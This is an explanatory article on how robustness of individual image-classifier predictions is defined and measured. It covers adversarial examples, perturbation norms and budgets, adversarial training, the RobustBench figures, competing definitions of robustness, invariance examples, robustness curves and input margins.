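# When a single image classification is robust and not merely correct: definitions and how they are measured

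## Why a high test score says little about one image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly. Robustness researchers instead study whether the label would stay the same if the picture changed slightly. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. Such a network can label a photograph correctly and then switch to a wrong label after a change that a person would hardly notice.

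Researchers define robustness for a single prediction in several ways, all based on the same few mathematical objects. Some measure the smallest change to the image that changes its label, or prove that no change within a certain distance does so. Others estimate how often the label stays the same under random changes, or check whether an explanation of the prediction remains stable.

### From pixels to a label

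A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as the screen can show). Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers commonly divide every number by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An image is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a change to the image is another list of 3,072 numbers, δ, added to x value by value.

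The classifier is a function f that turns x into K numbers, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the predicted label, ŷ(x), is the class with the highest one. A formula called the softmax converts logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label.

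The top probability is not a reliable sign of how far to trust a prediction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that standard networks, which are more fragile, often assign 95% or more to their chosen class, while networks built to withstand small changes typically assign 60 to 70% on CIFAR-10 images that they label correctly.

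Test accuracy is the fraction of test images for which the classifier's predicted label matches the true label y. These images are not used in training (CIFAR-10 sets aside 10,000). The fraction estimates the chance that the classifier will correctly label a new image of the same kind. It is computed only from the test images themselves, not from any images near them.

### What counts as a small change

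Defining which images are "near" x requires a measure of the size of δ. Two common measures are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ², and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank changes differently. If one of the 3,072 values changes by 0.5 and the others stay the same, both norms equal 0.5. If every value changes by 8/255, or about 0.031, the ℓ∞ norm is only 0.031 but the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74. The first change is therefore smaller by the ℓ2 norm but much larger by the ℓ∞ norm.

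A researcher then picks a budget ε, the greatest size allowed, and the changes within it form the perturbation set. Salvatore and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR images. This budget lets each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, move up or down by at most 8 steps, independently of the others, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of 8 steps is about 3% of the scale, and in most photographs it is invisible or looks like faint grain. The set is still too large to test every image in it. Counting whole steps only, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR image has 17 options, which makes 17 to the power 3,072 possible images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

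Computer vision researchers had long assumed that a tiny change to an image would not change the label a classifier gives it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this assumption fails for neural networks. They took an image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change, measured in ℓ2 length, that would make the network output the wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, this produced a hardly visible change to the image that changed its label.

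In one demonstration, researchers altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, had labelled correctly, until it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. The effect of a change depended on more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the images barely readable to a person still left accuracy at 51%, while changes designed to cause errors, about a sixteenth as large, reduced it to zero.

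Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images adversarial examples. The term now usually means an image x + δ, with δ in the perturbation set, that the classifier mislabels even if it labels x correctly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the existence of such images mainly to the networks' linear behaviour, and simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of an image's 3,072 pixel values, with weights of average size 0.01. If every value changes by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score, each change adds only about 0.0003, but together they raise the score by about 0.96. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same change per value and weights of the same average size raise the score by about 47.

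Goodfellow and colleagues also used adversarial examples as training material, and adversarial training has since become the main defence. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss within the budget instead:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of the maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

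The inner maximum stands for a search that starts from a random allowed change, repeatedly nudges every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value more than 8/255 from the original. The network then trains on the result. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual CIFAR-10 recipe uses ten such steps, so each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

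### Four cases and one score

Given a perturbation set, one can define stability for a single prediction. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a classifier ε-robust at x if ŷ(x′) = ŷ(x) for every image x′ within ε of x. This definition does not use the true label y, so whether a prediction is stable is a separate question from whether it is correct. Some researchers do compare against the true label, which gives a different notion of robustness.

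| | No allowed change alters the label | Some allowed change alters the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | correct and stable | correct and fragile |
| **Label is wrong** | wrong and stable | wrong and fragile |

Accuracy is the share of test images in the top row. Robust accuracy is the share in the top left cell, which the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. The difference between the two is the share of images in the correct and fragile cell.

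A classifier can in principle label every image correctly without being robust on any of them. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) describes a toy task in which a classifier must tell images with a vertical stripe from images with a horizontal one. The task also adds a tiny constant, too small to see, to every pixel of the vertical images and subtracts it from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A simple linear classifier can score 100% using the constant alone, but an invisible shift in brightness is then enough to flip its answer. A classifier that uses the direction of the stripe also scores 100%, and flipping its answer requires redrawing the stripe.

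The same accounting works for real networks, though they are less tidy. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) presented a set of adversarially trained networks, including a WideResNet-28-10, a common design 28 layers deep. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of such networks by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists this network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 87.33% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 as 60.73%. So of every 100 test images, about 61 are correct and stable, about 27 are correct and fragile, and about 13 are wrong (the rounding adds one). These two figures don't show how many of the 13 are stable.

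The figure of 27 for correct but fragile images is, if anything, too low. Nobody can search the whole perturbation set, so RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a standard battery of four automated searches for adversarial examples, and counts an image as robust when all four fail. A better search might still succeed. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat such robust accuracies as upper bounds, which makes the correct but fragile share a lower bound.

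The 2021 network was strong for its size and now ranks 29th. Here it is beside the leader, from Bartoldson and colleagues, and two other entries that clearly illustrate the point about accuracy.

| Network (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255) | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct and fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 94.78% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 87.33% | 60.73% | 26.60% |
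| MixedNUTS (2024) | 95.19% | 69.71% | 25.48% |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |

The ordinary network and MixedNUTS, which combines a standard network with a robust one, differ in accuracy by less than half a percentage point. AutoAttack can overturn every correct prediction by the ordinary network, but only about a quarter of those by MixedNUTS. Of the two WideResNet-28-10s, the ordinary one scores seven points higher on the test set, so anyone choosing by test score would take it.

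Progress at the top of the RobustBench ranking has been slow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from that ranking, the newest from 2024, and found an average accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. Bunzel ranks a different network first than RobustBench does. That network, MeanSparse, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% in Bunzel's survey and 73.10% in RobustBench's table. The order of the top two networks depends on which figure is used, but with either one, about a fifth of the test images are still classified correctly but not robustly.

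Harder tasks show the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a WideResNet-28-10 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained in the same way reaches 62.41% accuracy and 32.06% robust accuracy, so nearly half of its correct answers are fragile. ImageNet has larger photographs and a thousand classes. The best ImageNet entry on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, a copy of the ranking, has 78.62% accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy, with the allowed perturbations half the usual size for CIFAR. An ordinary ImageNet network in the same table has 76.52% accuracy and, again, zero robust accuracy.

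Some of these flips occur because the altered image no longer clearly shows its original class. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 altered test images that their best network got wrong and had them classified by three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the network because the altered image looked like that class. So a change of 8/255 can be visible on images this small, at least when the search targets a network that is already fairly robust. The exact count deserves little weight because the panel consisted of only three colleagues and a language model. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's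 robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the network still misclassifies many altered images that the labellers recognised.

### When only one prediction matters

The percentages above describe collections of images, but a person who depends on a classifier usually has only one. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a patient, who has little use for a model's average performance and wants to know whether its prediction is reliable for them. If a classifier with the same figures as the 2021 network labels the patient's scan correctly, there is still about a 30% chance that the scan belongs to the fragile group (26.60 out of 87.33), and the test score doesn't show whether it does.

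Robust accuracy also doesn't show whether the classification of one new image is robust. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that it is a property of the model over a particular test set, and that checking a new image normally requires running the attacks again on that image or attempting a formal proof. Both can be too slow for a system that must answer at once.

Stability has a practical advantage over correctness because one can test it without knowing the right answer. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurance company that uses a classifier to decide who is eligible for a product. If a rejected applicant objects, it may be hard to establish whether they were really eligible, since there is no reference answer for such a case. The company can still test whether slightly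 different details on the form would have changed the decision. Scher and Trügler suggest that it might run this test on every application beforehand and send the less robust decisions to a human to review.

The inputs here are entries on a form rather than pixels, but the same reasoning applies to a scan or a photograph. However, if the model has badly misjudged an applicant, its decision may well be both wrong and stable, so that small corrections to the form don't change it. The company could then use the test result to make a bad decision look justified.

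## What a definition of robustness has to fix

The insurer's bad decision could pass as robust because the test compared each new decision only with the original. Someone who knew the right answer and compared the new decisions with it would have judged the original decision not robust. Two people can therefore test the same prediction with the same small changes and reach opposite verdicts.

A definition of robustness has to specify which label the prediction on a changed image must match, which changes to the image count, and whether the prediction must survive all of those changes or only most of them. Definitions used in research on adversarial examples nearly always require it to survive all of them, because an attacker needs only one change that works. Definitions that require only most are used for random changes. The choices of label and of which changes count vary more from paper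 to paper.

### Which label the new prediction has to match

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use by the label with which they compare the new prediction. They write h for the classifier, so h(x) is the predicted label, and c for the rule that gives every image its true label. An attacker replaces the image x with an image x′ at most a distance r away. The attack succeeds under each definition if:

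- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x)
- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

Each condition yields two figures for a classifier. The risk is the chance that a randomly drawn x has a successful x′ within distance r. For the error region, that is

Risk(r) = Pr[some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

The robustness is the average distance from x to the nearest successful x′.

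Suppose x is a handwritten 3, so c(x) = 3. A small change can either leave it a 3 or close its loops to make it an 8. The three definitions apply to the possible outcomes as follows.

| First prediction h(x) | What x′ shows, c(x′) | New prediction h(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
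| 3 | 8 | 3 | fails | fails | attack succeeds |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | attack succeeds | attack succeeds | fails |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | fails | attack succeeds | attack succeeds |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | attack succeeds | fails | fails |

The top row is the ordinary adversarial example, and all three definitions count it. They part ways when the digit really has become an 8. A classifier that goes on answering 3 is now wrong, but only the error-region definition registers this, and the other two penalise a classifier that correctly switches to 8. In the last two rows the classifier misread the digit from the start. Prediction change then treats a persistent mistake as robust and a corrected one as a failure. (Under the other two definitions the original image already counts as a failure, at distance zero.)

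All three definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the original prediction was correct, so h(x) equals c(x), which makes prediction change and corrupted instance the same condition. The second is that small changes never alter the true label, so c(x′) equals c(x), which makes corrupted instance and error region the same. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both assumptions can hold for images, when x and x′ look alike to a person and the classifier was right about x, but not in general. They recommend the error region as the default because it is the only definition that guarantees that the classifier mislabels x′. It also gives a perfect classifier infinite robustness, whereas the other two can give such a classifier a low score for changing its prediction when the true label changes.

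The error-region definition requires knowing c(x′), but altered images come without labels. Benchmarks therefore use the label of the original. Robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues define it, compares the prediction for every altered image with the correct class of x, so it follows the corrupted-instance definition. Nobody has a formula for the true label of a photograph, but some artificial problems have one, which lets researchers compute c(x′). *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) examines a task in which the true answer depends only on the input's position along a single direction. Changes at right angles to that direction do not affect the answer, so the paper measures a model's sensitivity to those changes alone.

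To see how much the definitions can differ, Diochnos and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. An input is a string of 100 bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and distance is the number of bits that differ. The true rule is a monotone conjunction, which outputs "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. The learner has to guess the list from examples. They proved that the prediction-change robustness is exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the length of the learned list. The corrupted-instance robustness also grows with |h|. The error-region robustness instead grows with the length of the shorter of the two lists, learned or true, and is infinite if the learner has found the true rule.

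They then ran a standard learning method called FIND-S, which starts with all 100 bits on its list and crosses off any bit that is 0 in a "yes" example. When the true list has 20 bits or more, "yes" examples are so rare (about one in a million for 20 bits) that the 7,232 training examples almost never include one, and the learned list keeps all 100 bits. A random input has about 50 zeros, so it takes about 50 flips to change the learned rule's answer to "yes". With a true list of 20 bits, about ten flips change the correct answer to "yes" while the learned rule still answers "no". The rule therefore looks about five times as robust by prediction change or corrupted instance as it does by error region. Its ordinary error rate is below 0.01%, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. With another learning method, whose list is never longer than the true one, the three figures were much closer.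 The size of the gap depends on the learner, and bit strings are very different from photographs, but the example proves that the choice of reference label can change measured robustness severalfold.

### Stable is not the same as robust

Calling a prediction "robust" usually suggests that it is also correct, and some researchers use a separate word for predictions that only stay the same when the input is altered. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) defines both terms in its work on decision trees and ensembles of trees that vote on a label. A classifier is stable on an input x if it gives every allowed alteration of x the same label as x, and robust on x if that label is also correct. The paper requires correctness because a classifier that gives every input the same label is stable everywhere but has no predictive value.

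In one of their examples, three trees vote on an input whose first value is 11, which an attacker may raise or lower by up to 2. The correct label is +1. One tree votes wrongly if the value drops to 10 or below, and another if it rises above 12. No value makes both wrong, so at least two trees always vote +1 and the prediction is robust, even though two of the three trees are not. If the correct label were −1, the votes would be the same and the prediction would be stable but not robust, because it would be wrong.

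Usage is not settled. Ngnawé and colleagues define ε-robustness without reference to the true label, and Calzavara and colleagues call the same property stability. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) proposes a measure of stability for unlabelled images, for use with networks that label every pixel, for instance as polyp or benign tissue. For a patch of adjacent pixels that the network has labelled "polyp", the method computes the ℓ2 budget that an attacker would need to change at least 90% of those labels. A large budget means that slight changes to the image will not make the predicted polyp disappear, but it does not show that the prediction is correct.

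### When stability is the fault

A classifier can be wrong because it keeps the same label, as when the 3 was changed into an 8 and the classifier still labeled it 3. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an image an invariance adversarial example. It lies within ε of x, and people label it differently from x, but the classifier gives both the same label. They call the usual kind, where the classifier's label changes but the content does not, a sensitivity adversarial example.

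Tramèr and colleagues trace both kinds to a mismatch between norms and what people see. In one example, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch recognisable. A classifier that is stable for every change up to 19 must therefore call the pineapple a goldfinch. Setting the limit below 19 excludes the pineapple from the perturbation set, but it also excludes the harmless noise, so the classifier could still fail on that noise. A distance measure would avoid this dilemma if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because it could be used to label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

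Their experiments used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and used the difference between them to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

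One of the tested networks came with a proof that it labels at least 87% of test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original digit's label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is sound, but it only guarantees that the network keeps the original digit's label, and many of the altered images no longer show that digit.

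Comparison with an ordinary network suggests that the large budget, 0.4 or 102 steps out of 255, is only part of the reason for the insensitivity. On the images at 0.4 that people had relabelled, the ordinary network agreed with the people's labels 51% of the time, while five networks built for robustness agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also did worse than the ordinary one on images altered by much more than that, so their insensitivity extended beyond the changes used in training. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that robust training favours features that survive large changes and happen to predict the label in a tidy dataset. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 and remains so under noise of size 0.4, although brightness has little to do with being an 8.

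In a follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues asked whether training could fix both faults. They had ten people label 500 of the algorithm's altered digits, then trained a small MNIST network on these digits together with ordinary adversarial examples.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered digits | On sensitivity examples | On invariance examples |
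|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of example at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training again made the network worse at noticing real changes of digit. Mixed training recovered a little over half of the loss but did not beat the ordinary network on invariance examples. Each robustness figure rests on only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little. Adding the invariance examples after adversarial training worked less well than adding them during it. Rauter and colleagues also found that the algorithm's own labels were unreliable, because an ordinary network retrained on them fell to 7.9% accuracy on unaltered digits. This does not undermine the earlier result, because Tramèr and colleagues relied on human labels to decide which digits had changed.

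The problem also occurs in colour photographs, at smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which 25/255 reliably misleads people on CIFAR-10. Even the standard 8/255 seems slightly too large for CIFAR-10. From a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their label, so human accuracy levels off near 90%. They project that network accuracy will level off at about the same figure as data and computing power increase. If their estimate is right, a network that scored 100% would be giving some images labels that people reject. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that attacks should produce only images that still fit their original label.

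*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, for two classes and a small budget ε, robust classifiers stay close to the Bayes classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error. The distance between them in the space of inputs is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough, so it shrinks to zero as the budget does. The theorem assumes classifiers flexible enough to take any shape, which real networks only approximate.

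### One norm and one budget

A definition of robustness has to specify which changes count by giving, for every image x, the set of images that may replace it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) writes this set as B(x) and gives the ℓ2 ball, all images within an ℓ2 distance r of x, as the common example. The ball is symmetric, meaning that if x′ is in the ball around x, then x is in the ball around x′. Other sets are not symmetric. For example, an attacker who may only insert words into a text cannot turn the altered text back into the original, because that would require deleting words. This matters once a classifier is in use, because an input may already have been altered when it arrives, so the defender has to consider every original it could have come from.

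Most image research uses a norm and a single budget, and the choice of budget can decide which classifier looks better. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue for plotting a robustness curve instead. For each budget ε, the curve gives the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some change of size ε or less:

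R(ε) = Pr[some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y]

Here f is the classifier and y is the true label of x. The curves cover five small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. At three common ℓ∞ budgets, the error rates were as follows.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Wide margins plus adversarial training | Wide margins for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
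| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255. A researcher who reported only one budget could honestly recommend it or advise against it, depending on the budget. These networks are much weaker than current ones, and the attacks behind the curves may miss some successful changes, but the ranking could still reverse between budgets. Risse and colleagues show that for any two separate sets of budgets, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust than the other at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second.

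Curves can cross when, for example, one classifier has half its images very close to the decision boundary and the rest far away, while another has all its images at the same moderate distance. At a small budget, the first fails on half the images and the second on none. At twice that budget, the first still fails on half, but the second fails on all. The choice of norm can also reverse a ranking. Of two networks in the study, one was more robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and the other at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, both typical values.

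Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported a single budget, and they knew of no stated reasons for the customary values. A fixed budget also gives developers a target to train towards. On MNIST, the curve of a network trained for a budget of 0.1 bends at about 0.1, which could mean that training had pushed the boundary just beyond the tested distance. For a single image, the curve reduces to the image's critical ε, the budget at which the answer first becomes wrong. An image that passes at 1/255 could have a critical ε of 2/255 or 20/255.

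### Weighing changes by direction and region

Reporting every budget does not help if the norm itself treats harmless and harmful changes alike. In 2025 Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a measure that also takes account of the direction of a change. They call a direction unsafe at x if moving far enough along it reaches an image of another class. The threat of a change δ is then

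d(x, δ) = the maximum, over unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

The term ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u, and g(x, u) is the distance along u at which the true label changes. If the true label changes after 10 units along the only unsafe direction, a change of length 8 in that direction has a threat of 0.8. A change of the same ℓ2 length at right angles to that direction, or directly opposite to it, has a threat of 0. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labelling rule is itself robust at a threshold of 1, so perfect robustness and perfect accuracy do not conflict at that threshold, as they can when threat is measured with a norm.

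Nobody knows the true class boundaries, so the working version estimates them from training images. It takes 50 representative images from every other class, treats the direction from x to each of them as unsafe, and assumes that the label changes halfway there. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, this gives almost 50,000 directions per image. In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all have an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, close to the maximum. Their threat scores are 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for random noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for the change that turns the image into another class. The class-changing edit correctly scores highest, but a threshold of 1 would exclude the blurred picture, which still shows a rose hip. Across 150 kinds of common corruption, applied to 5,000 images, the measure separated most harmless changes from those that alter the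 class, which the ℓ∞ norm could not do. A neural network trained on human judgements of similarity did about as well, but such networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attack.

One variant counts only the pixels inside a chosen region, such as the outline of the main object. In one test image, a change to the background alone scored 1.4 on the basic measure and 0 on the regional one, while a change to the object alone scored 0.68 on the basic measure and 1.78 on the regional one. Another variant requires less stability between similar classes, so confusing two breeds of hound matters less than confusing a hound with a fire engine.

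Muthukumar and colleagues then re-scored six robust ImageNet networks, counting only changes that were within 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and also low in threat. The best network's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. The network ranked last by the norm alone rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking the one above it, which reached 13%. Higher scores were expected because the new set contains fewer changes, so the change in ranking is more informative. The true figures are probably lower, because the attacks searched the ordinary ℓ∞ set and the researchers then scaled the changes they found down to fit the new one. To their surprise, the regional and class-based variants gave almost the same scores as the basic one. The method is also hard to apply to a single new prediction, because the unsafe directions lead to images of *other* classes, and finding them requires the image's own class, which the classifier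 is supposed to supply.

Robust accuracy in this work still compares the new prediction with the original image's label. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that it therefore measures stability, not correctness, and that requiring more stability than the task allows leads to wrong predictions.

### A limit for every classifier

No classifier can be stable on every possible image, however it is trained. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider all possible images of n by n pixels with a fixed number of brightness levels, and any rule for sorting them into classes. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image and no more than half of all possible images, so at most one non-empty class is not interesting. They call an image robust if no change of a given size alters its label, which is the prediction-change definition.

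Their theorem limits the share of images in an interesting class that can be robust. For colour images of n by n pixels and any t above 0, less than 2·exp(−2t²) of the class keeps its label however an attacker alters up to 2 + t√3·n colour values. When n is 224 and t is 1.63, that share is less than 1%. So for at least 99% of the images in the class, some alteration of at most 634 of the 150,528 colour values, or 0.4% of them, changes the label.

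The proof treats images as points in a graph and links any two that differ in a single value. In such a graph, a set containing at most half the points grows very quickly when one adds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If more than 1% of a class lay over 634 steps from its edge, every image within 634 steps of those images would also belong to the class, but there are more such images than the class contains. The limit is close to the best possible, because a rule that only checks whether the sum of an image's values is above or below the halfway mark comes within a constant factor of it.

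The theorem covers any labelling rule, including a person's. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels each image on a screen and leaves meaningless static unlabelled. Most of the images this person labels must be a small change away from being unlabelled. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with line drawings, where a few strokes alter a small share of the pixels but can add a recognisable parachute to a picture, or even to static. A classifier that sees as people do should change its answer in such cases, so the theorem does not show that classifiers must make mistakes. Diochnos and colleagues proved a limit that does concern mistakes, for uniformly random strings of n bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits (117 out of 10,000) can make it wrong on half. Dai and Gifford's limit applies even to a perfect classifier, whereas this one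 does not, because a perfect classifier has no errors for the attacker to reach.

Neither result establishes how robust a classifier can be on photographs. Diochnos and colleagues say their result does not cover the distributions that produce real images. Dai and Gifford count every possible image equally, and nearly all possible images look like static. Photographs are such a tiny share that all of them could fall in the 1% the theorem excludes. The theorem also allows each altered value to change anywhere between black and full brightness, so it places no useful limit on robustness to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, under which many values can change, but each only slightly.

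## The distance from an image to the nearest change of label

A fixed budget turns each prediction into a pass or a fail. Measuring how far an image can move before its label changes gives a number instead. The input margin of an image x is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted label:

Δ(x) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all changes δ with ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in whichever norm the researcher has chosen. The margin is also the largest radius within which the prediction is stable. For example, if an image has an ℓ∞ margin of 5/255, its prediction is stable at a budget of 4/255 and fragile at 6/255. At exactly 5/255, two classes tie for the highest score, and papers differ on whether a tie counts as a new label. Other names for the margin include robust radius, minimum distortion and adversarial distance.

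Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined the margin for two-class problems in the ℓ2 norm and defined a classifier's robustness as the average margin over all images. This average does not depend on the true labels, so it includes misclassified images.

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, used the ℓ∞ norm, called the margin "pointwise robustness" and proposed two statistics to summarise it over many images. Both ignore margins above a threshold ε:

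- **Adversarial frequency:** the share of images with Δ(x) ≤ ε
- **Adversarial severity:** the average of Δ(x) over those images only

Suppose the threshold is 20 steps out of 255 and a classifier has margins of 2, 30, 30 and 30 steps on four images. Its frequency is 25% and its severity is 2, where a lower severity figure is worse. A second classifier, with margins of 18, 18, 18 and 30, has a frequency of 75% and a severity of 18. It fails more often than the first, but only under much larger changes. The average margins over all four images, 23 and 21 steps, hide this difference almost completely. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important than severity, since a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time.

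### An exact formula for linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, simple algebra gives the margin. Each class k has a score wₖ·x + bₖ, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Let A be the predicted class and B a rival, let g be A's score minus B's, and let w = w_A − w_B. Adding a change δ to the image changes the gap to g + w·δ, so the two scores are equal when w·δ = −g. The remaining step is to find the smallest δ that satisfies this equation.

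In the ℓ2 norm, w·δ can never be larger in size than ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, and it reaches that limit when δ points along w or directly against it. The smallest sufficient change therefore has length g/‖w‖₂. In the ℓ∞ norm, the best use of a budget is to move every pixel value by the full amount in whichever direction narrows the gap. A budget of ε then narrows it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w, so the margin is g/‖w‖₁. Both are cases of one formula:

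Δ(x) = score gap / dual norm of the weight difference

The dual norm is the largest amount by which a change of size 1 can alter the gap. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm.

If an image has only two pixels and the weight difference is (3, 4), the ℓ2 norm of that difference is √(9 + 16) = 5 and its ℓ1 norm is 3 + 4 = 7.

| Score gap | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
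| 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| 5 | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 |

With a gap of 1, the smallest ℓ2 change is (−0.12, −0.16), which lowers the gap by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The smallest ℓ∞ change lowers both pixels by 0.143. If the classifier has labelled both images correctly, they count equally toward its test accuracy, even though one tolerates five times as much change as the other.

The formula does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so the change it gives may not be allowed. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the unrestricted distance is a lower bound on the true one, since restricting the allowed changes cannot make the distance shorter.

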